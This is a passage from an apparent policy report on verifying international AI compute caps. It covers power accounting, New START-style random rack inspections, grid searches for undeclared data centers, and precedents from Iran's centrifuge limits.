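A large positive result suggests that the site is running chips that are not on the list. Scher and Thiergart propose the check to build confidence that a site has no undeclared chips. They warn that it is difficult at sites that mix older and newer chips, or AI chips with ordinary ones. At such sites, the expected draw depends on which machines are busy. An idle H100 server draws about 6 kilowatts less than one running a demanding training job, so an operator who idles a thousand of them can run about 6 megawatts of undeclared equipment without changing the total.

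The check detects some false lists much better than others:

| What is false about the list | Measured power compared with expected power | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips run alongside all the declared ones | Higher | Yes, if the difference exceeds the error in the expected draw |
| Undeclared chips run while some declared ones are off | About the same | No |
| The chips are a different model with the same total draw | About the same | No |
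| Undeclared chips are in storage | The same | No, but they do no computing either |
| Some declared chips are really at another site | Lower | Perhaps, but the operator can say that they were idle or waste electricity to close the gap |

The 231-megawatt site belongs in the third row. Its declared 413 CloudMatrix systems should draw 231 megawatts and the meter reads 231, so no power is unexplained. The check would catch an operator who replaced every Ascend with a Blackwell, because 159,000 Blackwells would draw 320 megawatts. It would miss an operator who installed only enough Blackwells to draw 231 megawatts.

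An inspector may not notice undeclared chips even when they raise the meter reading. Newkirk and colleagues had an average error of 11 percent even though they knew both the chip and the job. Suppose an operator declares 400 CloudMatrix systems, which should draw 224 megawatts, and the meter reads 249. The declared chips could be working harder than expected, or the extra 25 megawatts could be powering 45 more CloudMatrix systems or 172 GB200 racks, which would do more than twice as much computing as those 45 systems. The inspector can't tell which from the meter alone.

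*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) provides some evidence that power predictions from chip lists are roughly right. For AI supercomputers whose owners had published a power figure, power calculated from chip type and number had a correlation of 0.97 with the published figures. But a correlation across machines of very different sizes can be high even when the errors at single sites are large, and only 15 percent of the machines in the dataset had a published figure. The calculation also gives peak power, while average use is usually much lower, and it applies the same multiplier for surrounding equipment to every chip. A treaty could improve on this by using separate figures for each system, measured under an agreed test.

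Power accounting does not work if the operator makes the lighter declaration, which gives only each chip type's share of the power. Without the number of chips, there is no expected draw to compare with the meter reading, and that comparison is the only check a meter allows. For example, a statement that all the power goes to CloudMatrix systems is as consistent with a reading of 50 megawatts as with one of 231.

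### What a declaration gives away

The draft agreement would give the United States and China registers of each other's AI clusters, with locations, down to clusters with about half a million dollars' worth of hardware. The coalition's technical body has to protect commercial and state secrets, but it must also pass everything it receives, including the registers, to both governments without filtering.

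A declared chip list would also give a military planner a list of targets. Scher and colleagues even see an advantage in gathering chips into fewer places, because other countries could more easily disable them if their owner broke the agreement. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar in the 1991 START I treaty, when they exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement. Classifying a chip list in this way would keep it from the public, but the rival country would still have it.

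Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers. The draft therefore allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, although they acknowledge that other countries might see this as unfair. Under a power cap, the owner of a secret site could instead declare nothing and accept the default factor, but a site full of Ascend chips would then be counted as having more than twice its actual computing capacity.

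A register would reveal other commercial secrets besides Huawei's output and customers. Serial numbers can show which distributor sold a chip and when, so a list from a Chinese site with smuggled Blackwells would help American investigators find the smugglers. Network connections would show how a company organizes its training runs.

Declaring shares would keep serial numbers, the network layout and any chips in storage secret, but it would hide the number of working chips much less well than it seems to. Anyone who knows that a site draws 231 megawatts and runs only CloudMatrix systems can divide by 1.46 kilowatts and get 159,000 Ascends, probably to within 10 or 20 percent. A rival government that receives both the shares and the meter readings can therefore work out most of what a chip list would contain.

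Inspectors could limit this leak by holding the data for each site and publishing only the national total, since the power cap requires just one figure for each country. Baker and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for more sensitive information, in which devices that both sides had examined in advance would confidentially analyze the models, data and code that a site uses. Adding up chip speeds is far simpler than checking a training run, so a device for this purpose should be easier to build. However, a rival would have to trust the total without seeing the entries behind it.

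### Starting from chips or from power

Scher and Thiergart argue that treaties should track AI chips rather than data centers, and much of their case also counts against tracking power. One reason is that operators can split a training run across many sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each, perhaps at 30 percent higher cost, which a government determined to cheat could afford. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and its electricity use would be hard to notice. A list that records chips from the factory onward covers small sites as well as large ones.

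Most data centers also have little to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that non-AI work used more than 80 percent of data-center power, though that share has probably fallen since. A rule that made countries declare every site above 5 megawatts would include classified government networks that contain no AI chips. A power cap on AI data centers has the same problem, because someone has to decide which buildings count, and the obvious test is whether they contain AI chips.

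Efficiency gains are another reason to count chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, hardware made three years from now would do about four times as much computing per megawatt as today's. The number of H100-equivalents on a chip list would rise automatically as operators installed faster models, while a power cap would stay accurate only if officials kept revising its conversion factors. The draft goes further and restricts research into more efficient AI chips, partly because they would make data centers easier to hide.

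A chip list depends on a complete record, and none exists for the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that further work could identify many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. Tracking from the factory works best for chips that pass through TSMC and a few memory suppliers. It would be harder for Huawei's chips, because foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. Serial numbers are weak evidence because a capable government could forge them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure digital identities for chips would take one to three years to develop and might require new hardware.

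A power meter depends much less on such records. It works for unregistered chips and for models that inspectors have never heard of. It also measures continuously, while a register can be 90 days out of date. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier to share. They rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification at clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but give it no role at smaller ones.

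For a power cap, a good compromise might be to declare how many racks of each system are in each building. This would make power accounting possible again without revealing serial numbers or network plans. A cheating operator would have to lie about something inspectors can see. The operator of the 231-megawatt site, for example, would have to declare about 6,600 CloudMatrix racks when the building held 1,590 racks of a different design.

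## Spot checks: what New START-style inspections could confirm

Catching that lie requires looking at some of the racks, but not all 6,600. Nuclear arms control has a tested way to check a long declaration by examining a small part of it. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, required each side to declare its whole force and let the other examine a few items at short notice.

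### How New START checked a declaration

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. Missiles carry different numbers of warheads, much as data centers do different amounts of computing per megawatt. The 1991 START treaty handled this with something like a conversion factor. Each side counted the other's launchers and multiplied by a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, usually the most that type had carried in tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. A country could get a lower number for some missiles by removing warheads under agreed rules, as a data center operator could get a lower factor by proving what a site contains.

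New START instead counted the warheads actually on each missile. It kept a crude factor only for bombers, counting each as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

Counting actual warheads required detailed declarations. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, usually its serial number, and each government had to report most changes within five days. By February 2023, they had exchanged 25,449 notifications and carried out 328 inspections.

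Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons. The other eight, "Type Two" inspections, were mainly for sites that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair sites. On a Type One visit to a missile or submarine base, the inspectors could count the warheads on one missile, so the United States could check at most ten Russian missiles a year, out of several hundred.

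The order of events mattered as much as the quota, because the host had to commit to a full list of warhead counts before it knew which entry the inspectors would check. According to *New START ABA*, the U.S. government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, the inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming but could wait up to four hours after the team landed to name the base. The host then had one hour to stop missiles, and anything large enough to hide one, from leaving the base. When the inspectors arrived there, the escorts gave them a list of how many warheads each missile carried, and the team leader then chose a missile to inspect. The host could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

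### How the inspections ended

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia barred visits to its sites, citing problems with its own inspectors' access to American ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending data. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The United States, Russia and China agreed in November to discuss nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps toward limits.

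*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including New START's. Without inspections, the United States could judge Russia's compliance less precisely. In the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), officials were highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but they thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. If a country withdrew from a power cap in the same way, outsiders could still estimate the size of its data centers from satellite images, but they could no longer check its chip mix.

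### How many racks to check

Suppose that a share f of the racks on an operator's list are false, and inspectors check n racks at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of finding nothing wrong, so the chance that all n checks find nothing is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false rack is therefore

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The true chance is slightly higher, because inspectors do not check the same rack twice.

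If 5 percent of the racks are false, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only 1 percent are false, inspectors need to sample 299 for the same chance. Dividing three by the false share gives the approximate sample size. This number hardly depends on the size of the site, so 59 racks would be about one in 50 at a 100-megawatt CloudMatrix site and less than one in 100 at the 231-megawatt site.

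By the same formula, inspecting ten missiles a year under New START gave a 40 percent chance of catching a country that had misreported 5 percent of its missiles, and a 10 percent chance if it had misreported 1 percent. Over five years, the chances rose to 92 and 39 percent. The inspections therefore also had to rely on deterrence. Edward Warner, who represented the Pentagon in the negotiations, told senators that they would help deter cheating because each side would know that the other could uncover false reports, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

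The effect of false racks on a power cap depends on how much computing they add. If a site declares only CloudMatrix systems but 5 percent of its power goes to GB200 racks, it has about 7 percent more computing than declared. That is a smaller error than the 8 to 11 percent that uncertainty about smuggled chips alone could add to China's fleet average.

However, racks that use 5 percent of a site's power can be a much smaller share of its racks. A 100-megawatt CloudMatrix site would list about 2,860 racks, and 143 of them would use 5 megawatts. Only 34 GB200 racks would use the same power. If a cheater replaced the 143 Huawei racks with 34 GB200 racks, the other 109 racks on the list would not exist, and inspectors drawing from the list would still find false entries 5 percent of the time. But a careful cheater would replace only 34 Huawei racks and leave the other 109 in place, switched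 off. Only 1.2 percent of the listed racks would then be false, and a sample of 59 would have just a 51 percent chance of including one.

Inspectors could deal with this by measuring the power of each rack they check and asking why an idle one was listed as running. They could also choose racks in proportion to the power they draw, which would make a GB200 rack four times as likely to be chosen as a CloudMatrix rack. A sample of 59 would then be enough again. Choosing racks this way requires a meter for each rack, but those meters might well expose the 145-kilowatt racks on their own.

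The table shows how much extra computing could remain hidden if inspectors choose racks this way and find nothing wrong. If the false share were larger than the one in the second column, inspectors would have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

| Racks checked | False share of power | Extra computing if GB200 racks replace CloudMatrix | Extra computing if Vera Rubin racks replace Atlas 950 |
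|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 12% | 30–39% |
| 59 | 5% | 7% | 16–20% |
| 100 | 3% | 4% | 10–12% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.3% | 3–4% |

The newest systems need larger samples because their efficiency varies more. Limiting the error to 7 percent would require sampling roughly 145 to 185 racks instead of 59, which is still a small part of a large site.

### One false site among many

A country could also put all its false racks in one place. A country with 20 equal sites might allow ten visits a year, the same as New START's Type One quota. If 5 percent of the power at every site goes to undeclared Nvidia racks, checking six racks on each visit gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding one within a year. If one site is entirely false and the other 19 are honest, the national error is the same, but inspectors have only a 50 percent chance of visiting the false site that year, however many racks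 they check elsewhere.

Short visits to many sites are therefore better than thorough visits to a few. Inspectors could also use some of their quota on sites that look suspicious, such as a building whose cooling equipment does not suit the hardware on its list.

### What an inspector does at a rack

Once inside, an inspector has to identify the hardware. The large systems are easy to tell apart with the doors open. A CloudMatrix compute rack has 32 chips and optical links, while an NVL72 has 72 chips and copper cables. Eight-chip servers such as the H100, B200 and Atlas 650E are harder to distinguish because they could be in similar racks, so someone would have to slide out a server and take off its cover. An operator might also replace only one server in each rack. Inspectors could respond by opening one server at random in every rack they choose, and the formula would then apply to servers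 instead of racks.

Under New START, each country exhibited its new types of missile so that the other could record their distinguishing features. On later visits, inspectors could measure a missile and compare it with those records. Huawei and Nvidia could similarly exhibit one opened rack of each new model so that inspectors could record its dimensions, weight and power at full load. This should be less sensitive than exhibiting a missile, since both companies sell these systems to customers.

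An operator can falsify labels and software readouts as well as serial numbers. Disguising a Blackwell chip as an Ascend would take more than relabeling it, because the chip packages and circuit boards look different. A government might still manage it with false covers or specially made boards, so inspectors might need the right to send a few chips to a laboratory that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip layout against its design as an open research problem, but telling a few known products apart should be much easier than proving that a chip contains no hidden changes.

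The operator must hand over the rack list before the inspectors choose which racks to check, and must not be able to predict or influence their choice. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes the same order for records of AI work, with the operator committing to the records before random samples are drawn from them. Inspectors may add racks that look odd, but the formula covers only those chosen at random.

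An hour's warning before a visit is probably too short for an operator to swap out dozens of connected, liquid-cooled racks, but it is long enough to shut them down and close the hall for "repairs". New START addressed a similar problem by letting inspectors choose another base or go home without using up a visit if fewer than half of a base's land-based missiles were present. A power cap could apply that rule to closed halls, and inspectors could check the site's meter for a sudden drop in power use after the visit was announced.

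After the visit, the operator could bring the Nvidia racks back. The 1991 treaty dealt with this problem at mobile missile factories with a fence and a single gate where inspectors could weigh and measure large vehicles. New START dropped those gates, at a time when Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year. Data centers replace hardware far more often, so the older arrangement suits them better. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras to check that declared chips stay in their data centers, and a camera at the loading dock would also record new racks arriving. Inspectors could also put seals on racks, but *A system overview* warns against relying only on seals or hardware keys to prevent counterfeits and tampering.

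Even an honest list will contain mistakes. If 1 percent of the entries are clerical errors, a sample of 59 has a 45 percent chance of including one. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that random checks only have to catch a secret cheater once, but that the cheater may be able to pass off a mismatch as a malfunction. A sensible rule would be to respond to one wrong rack with a larger sample, perhaps 299 racks, rather than an accusation. Clerical errors should go in both directions, while a cheater's errors would all make the site look less efficient than it is.

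### Access and staffing

Scher and Thiergart consider physical inspections one of the few methods that could start immediately. They expect most of the others they review to need years of research, but add that more physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. Baker and colleagues think tamper-proof server enclosures still need development, but they consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews nearly ready to use. Through these, a technician could report having installed Nvidia racks at a supposed Huawei site.

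Access is the main obstacle. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says that data center inspections need the inspected country's permission, and warns that governments may find them intrusive. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) similarly points out that controls on American chip exports depend on audits inside China, where the United States has little leverage. An adjusted power cap would at least reward China's cooperation with a larger electricity allowance.

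New START limited how intrusive inspections could be, in ways that would also apply to data centers. A team had at most ten inspectors, who spoke to the base's staff only through escorts and had to ask the host to take any photographs for them. At a data center, covers could hide customer names and storage drives, and the inspectors would not need to see any models, code or data.

The staffing looks manageable. New START let each country keep a list of up to 300 inspectors, and a team could split into groups of two or more. If a pair needed half an hour for each rack, which is only a guess, five pairs could check 59 racks in six hours. Checking 299 racks would take them 30 hours, the full time New START allowed for an inspection at an air base.

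Under an efficiency-adjusted power cap, meters would measure electricity use all year, and inspectors would visit sites to test the conversion factor. A 2026 Uppsala University study of past inspection regimes found that international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as countries that inspect each other directly. For AI, the study suggests relying mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

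### Whether this is an inventory

Spot checks need a list that is more detailed than the declared chip mix. Suppose an operator declares that 20 percent of a site's power goes to Nvidia racks when the true share is 30 percent. If the operator has listed the model at every rack position, a tenth of the power goes to racks that do not match their entries, and 59 checks are almost certain to find one. If the operator has declared only the shares, inspectors cannot disprove the declaration from any single rack. They would expect about 12 Nvidia racks in their sample and find about 18. An honest site could produce 17 by luck, so they would have only about an even chance of a clear result.

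A list of racks by position and model is a coarse inventory, so the objection that an adjusted power cap needs one is partly right. But the list is much less detailed than the chip register in the draft superintelligence agreement. Inspectors don't have to count the 69,000 chips at a 100-megawatt CloudMatrix site, or even visit every rack, which would take the same five pairs about 12 days working around the clock. They also don't have to track each chip from factory to scrapyard. New START did require this kind of tracking for missiles, including those in storage, because a stored missile could later be deployed. Under a power cap, inspectors can ignore a stored chip until the operator plugs it in, when its rack has to appear on the list. Serial numbers on racks would still be useful, mainly to stop an operator from showing inspectors the same racks at two sites.

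Inspectors could do without a list if the parties accepted a larger error. They could choose 100 racks at random, with each rack's chance proportional to its power, and estimate the mix from what they found. If a fifth of the power went to GB200 racks and the rest to CloudMatrix, their estimate of that share would usually be within eight percentage points, and the conversion factor within about 8 percent. They would need access to the building and a way to draw the sample, such as a floor plan with power readings, but no declaration about chips.

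All of these samples come from buildings the inspectors know about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* notes that an earlier system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons focused on declared facilities and failed to detect major violations. Rack samples have the same weakness, because a country could keep its lists accurate while running smuggled Nvidia chips at an undeclared site.

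## Searching the grid for undeclared sites

Arms inspectors distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. It is correct if the listed sites contain what was declared, and complete if no site is missing. Chip lists, rack counts and spot checks test correctness, so they can make power data redundant only at declared sites.

Nuclear inspectors learned from Iraq how important it is to check for undeclared material. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, defines correctness as assurance that nobody has diverted declared material, and completeness as assurance that no undeclared material exists. The agency uncovered Iraq's covert weapons program in 1991, and its board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should verify both correctness and completeness, according to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021). Completeness remains harder to establish than correctness.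 For 2024, the agency vouched for all nuclear material in 75 states but only for the declared material in 61 others, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

Production records can show that AI chips are missing from the declarations, but not where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has located just 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. They argue that if a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. Their approach depends on reliable tracking inside Chinese factories, which a search of the power grid does not require.

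### The load of a small site

Dan Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* examines how small an undeclared site the American grid could reveal. The scenario is a training run split among many sites, each with 16 H100s, the most that the draft superintelligence agreement would leave unregistered. The servers at one site draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling adds an assumed 60 percent, for a continuous total of about 26 kilowatts. That is about as much as twenty average American households, which use 1.2 kilowatts each. Parshall therefore rules out home connections, which leaves about 21 million commercial and industrial meters.

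Electricity reaches those meters through lines that branch into smaller ones, so a site makes up a larger share of the load on each successive line.

| Point on the grid | Usual load or capacity | Share from a 16-chip site |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage line (115 kilovolts) | tens of megawatts | about 0.1% |
| Local substation | 10–100 megawatts | 0.03–0.3% |
| One wire of a neighborhood feeder line | about 2 megawatts | 1% at peak, 3–5% at the daytime minimum |
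| Transformer on a pole, serving homes | 25–50 kilowatts | half to more than all |

Utilities can compare successive levels with what engineers call an energy balance:

unexplained load = power entering a line − sum of the customers' meters − expected losses

Parshall tried this on recordings from the California Institute of Technology campus. At a substation meter carrying about one megawatt, ordinary equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts about once a day, enough to mask a 26-kilowatt site switching on. Subtracting the readings from meters further down the line reduced the typical variation to between 3.6 and 5.3 kilowatts, about a fifth to a seventh of the site's step. But the biggest daily jumps were still about 19 to 24 kilowatts when averaged over a minute or two, which leaves little margin. The campus meters take a reading every second, while utilities usually collect one every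 15 minutes or every hour. Nobody has yet tested the method at this scale of load on an ordinary utility feeder.

A precedent comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about the same as 16 H100s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity flowing through its feeder lines with the use recorded by customers' meters at about 9,000 points, and its wider smart-meter program cut theft by more than 80 percent. The comparison started late in that decline, so it probably accounts for only a small part of it. It also detects only stolen electricity, so it would miss a covert AI site that pays for its power.

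### Steady use on a separate meter

An AI site with its own electricity meter stands out because its load is so steady. Steadiness is usually measured by the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while chips that train around the clock come close to 1. Parshall estimates that 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. In a sample of 796 buildings that average at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for the roughly 490,000 US buildings that use this much power, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit.

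Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic, finding no distinguishing power signature even at 100 kilowatts, because the United States has millions of commercial customers with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock operations. In Parshall's data, very steady use seems to be much rarer than use of that size, which partly answers their objection. But the sample consists mostly of university and public buildings and probably has too few cold stores and telephone exchanges, so the real number of buildings to visit is likely to be higher than 3,700. Even ten times as many would be feasible if inspectors could spread the visits over two years.

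High-frequency readings might shorten the list. Parshall also looked for the regular rhythm of training that Kimpson and colleagues simulated at data center meters. In some tests, Parshall found it in every hour recorded at a building's main supply. The method is not ready for a national search, because one false alarm a day on each of the country's 200,000 feeder lines would add up to six million a month.

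### Chips behind a larger customer's meter

The search is much harder when the chips share a meter with a factory or another large customer, because the utility sees only the combined load. Parshall assumes that inspectors would notice an addition of 20 percent or more, so a host must normally use at least five times as much power as the hidden site. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 H100s in this way. The grid data cannot say which of them do, so inspectors would have to visit hosts at random:

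inspections per year = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ (2 × d)

Here N is the number of possible hosts, S is the number of hidden sites in the training run, g is the desired chance of finding at least one of them within two years, and d is the chance that a visit to a host with a hidden site finds it. The table uses g = 95 percent and d = 1. Its last column is for inspectors who don't know whether to look for 16-chip sites or larger ones.

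| Operations in the hidden run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year, site size known | Inspections a year, site size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces, makes about 30,000 visits a year. Parshall concludes that the inspection burden would be of the same order in many scenarios. It would be far lower for the larger runs, because they need more sites and inspectors have to find only one of them.

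Random inspections could hardly enforce a limit on smaller runs. One or two 16-chip sites could reach the draft superintelligence agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two years. By the same formula, finding one of them would take roughly 90,000 to 110,000 inspections a year.

Small hidden sites matter less under a power cap because it limits a country's total computing. The 1,313 sites in the last row together have about 21,000 H100s, around 1 percent of the roughly two million H100-equivalents thought to be in China. That is far less than the uncertainty about smuggled chips, and a few dozen hidden chips would make no practical difference. There are also fewer places to hide a larger site. A site with 2,048 H100s draws 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than a thousand American customers are large enough to hide that load. A site with 20,000 draws 32 megawatts, and satellites should be able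 to find it.

These estimates depend on favorable assumptions. If a visit to the right host succeeds only half the time, the number of inspections doubles. Parshall also assumes that grid data would expose every site that adds at least 20 percent to its host's load. A simple test based on monthly electricity use missed 17 to 26 percent of such sites, and misses at that rate would roughly double the number of inspections again. If both problems occurred, a run of 10²⁶ operations would require about 10,000 inspections a year, and a run of 10²⁵ would require more than 90,000.

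The study leaves out off-grid generation, which matters most when the suspect is a government. Scher and Thiergart point out that some aircraft carriers have reactors with an electrical output in the low hundreds of megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Analysis of utility records would not find a site with its own reactor, so inspectors would need satellite images or human sources.

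### A cautious figure for efficiency

Chip efficiency affects the search as well, since it determines how small a load inspectors have to investigate:

smallest load to investigate = amount of computing that matters ÷ highest plausible performance per watt

Sixteen H100s draw 26 kilowatts with cooling. By Parshall's estimates, an air-cooled Blackwell server with slightly more computing power draws 18 kilowatts, and two small liquid-cooled ones together draw about 15. Inspectors who looked for anything above 15 kilowatts would catch all three. They would also catch Huawei hardware, because 16 H100-equivalents at CloudMatrix's efficiency would draw about 38 kilowatts on the same assumptions.

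The search therefore needs only one cautious efficiency figure for the whole country, which inspectors can take from the specifications of the most efficient hardware that could plausibly be at a small site. They don't need to know the chip model at each address. Overestimating the efficiency of hidden chips only means checking more innocent buildings, but underestimating it is dangerous because inspectors would overlook real sites. A power cap's conversion factor has to be more accurate, since an error in either direction gives one country too much computing.

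The power level that inspectors search for has to fall as chips become more efficient. If efficiency grows 1.6 times a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, 16 H100-equivalents would draw about 6 kilowatts in three years, as much as five households. Inspectors could then no longer rule out homes as easily. Sacramento's utility has flagged customers who used as little as 3.8 kilowatts on average, so a search at that level is technically possible. But the utility passed its lists to the police, and a digital rights group sued.

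### Whether the method would work in China

Parshall limits the conclusion to the "domestic case", in which inspectors can trust the readings from the grid and from customers' meters. A Chinese agency looking for a private company's hidden chips would be in that position and would have good data. The state-owned State Grid supplies 1.1 billion people in 26 provinces, regions and municipalities, according to the World Economic Forum's *State Grid Corporation of China*. Figures also exist for single sites, such as S&P Global's report that electricity use at a Huawei Cloud data center in Gui'an had risen by 56.9 percent.

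Chinese grid companies already calculate energy balances. State Grid Xinjiang Electric Power (2025) announced that it had finished its line-loss calculation for the year. Parshall describes a similar check on the area served by each local transformer, where State Grid accepts a monthly loss of up to 7 percent. If losses are normally 3 percent, an unbilled load of 26 kilowatts would push them over that limit only in areas that use less than about 650 kilowatts on average. As in British Columbia, these checks would not detect a site that paid its bills.

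China's 2021 campaign against cryptocurrency mining partly tested its ability to find hidden computing. The central government ordered officials to analyze abnormal electricity use, and State Grid's Sichuan branch flagged 26 projects for closure. In Jiangsu province, however, officials monitored network traffic rather than the grid and found 4,502 internet addresses used for mining. Despite the ban, Cambridge researchers estimated that China still had 22 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining that September. Much of it had apparently gone underground, so good grid data did not quickly end hidden computing even when the government wanted to find it.

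For a foreign verifier, the government that supplies the grid data may be the one hiding the site. Scher and colleagues therefore treat finding chips at home and verifying another country's search as separate tasks. An energy balance shows whether two sets of records agree, but State Grid would control both. Foreign meters at a few substations would help check the totals, but the verifier would still need to know each customer's consumption to explain them.

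Random visits by foreign inspectors would not make up for this. A quota like New START's would allow 36 visits over two years. If China had as many possible hosts as the United States, 36 random visits would have a 95 percent chance of finding a 16-chip site only if almost 20,000 such sites existed. Together, those sites would have more than 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 15 percent of what China is thought to have. For 2,048-chip sites, the total needed for the same chance of detection would still be about 115,000 H100-equivalents.

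A foreign verifier would therefore have to choose most visits using evidence that China does not control. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites need no cooperation. The classifier they rely on found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Scher and colleagues note that large sites need transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. They also suggest visiting places such as aluminum smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centers. Baker and colleagues propose checking the records of companies that supply data centers with other specialized equipment.

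China's grid data would be more useful if the government had to hand them over before inspectors chose where to go. Inspectors could then connect their own meter at a suspicious building and compare its reading with the figure already submitted. Like a spot check of racks, this would test only the places they visited, but it wouldn't require a list of the chips inside.

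## Two older limits on unequal machines: Iran's centrifuges and Europe's fishing engines

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal limited centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The newer models did several times as much work as the oldest, and the deal removed this inequality by keeping nearly all the better machines out of use. The European Union limits its fishing fleet by engine power in kilowatts, and mostly ignores the fact that boats with equally powerful engines catch different amounts of fish.

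### What a centrifuge produces

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to increase its share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, fuel for power reactors is up to 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so plants connect many of them in groups called cascades.

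Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). For a batch of uranium, the formula is

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of uranium in the enriched product, the waste and the original feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. If the waste is 0.3 percent uranium-235, making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent takes about 4.7 SWU, and making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 193 SWU. A centrifuge's output in SWU per year is like a chip's speed in petaFLOP/s because both measure what the machine can do, regardless of its use.

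The range for each model in the table comes from Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), and the output in full-size cascades comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021). The last column multiplies the cascade figure by 5,060, the number of machines the deal allowed for enrichment.

| Model | Range of estimates (SWU a year) | In a working cascade (SWU a year) | 5,060 machines (SWU a year) |
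|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | about 0.8 | 0.5–1.0 | 2,500–5,100 |
| IR-2m | 4–5 | 3.67 | 18,600 |
| IR-4 | 4–5 | 3.3 | 16,700 |
| IR-6 | 6–10 | 5.25 | 26,600 |
| IR-8 | 16–24 | one machine installed | |
| IR-9 | 34–50 | one machine installed | |

An IR-2m therefore does about 4.6 times as much work as an IR-1, and an IR-6 about 6.6 times as much. Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Huawei's Atlas 950 differ by a similar factor, 4.2 to 5.1, in 16-bit performance per kilowatt.

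Manufacturers' figures are as unreliable for centrifuges as for chips. According to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges*, Iran at first claimed 2 to 3 SWU a year for the IR-1, which in practice produced about 0.8. The highest figures for the later models also come from Iranian officials and media. Iran Watch suspects that some of these figures are based on kilograms of uranium gas instead of kilograms of uranium, which would make them 1.47 times as large. Nvidia's speed figures with structured sparsity cause similar confusion.

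### One permitted model

Iran agreed to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also took part. The plan limited Iran for ten years to 5,060 centrifuges for enriching uranium, all of them IR-1s, in no more than 30 cascades at the Natanz plant. Another 1,044 IR-1s could stay at the Fordow plant, but Iran could not keep any uranium there. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015), the total of 6,104 was about a third of what Iran had installed before.

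Iran stored the remaining machines in a hall at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. It could take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace a failed IR-1, and only after the IAEA confirmed the failure. Iran could test a few newer machines, provided it did not accumulate enriched uranium from them.

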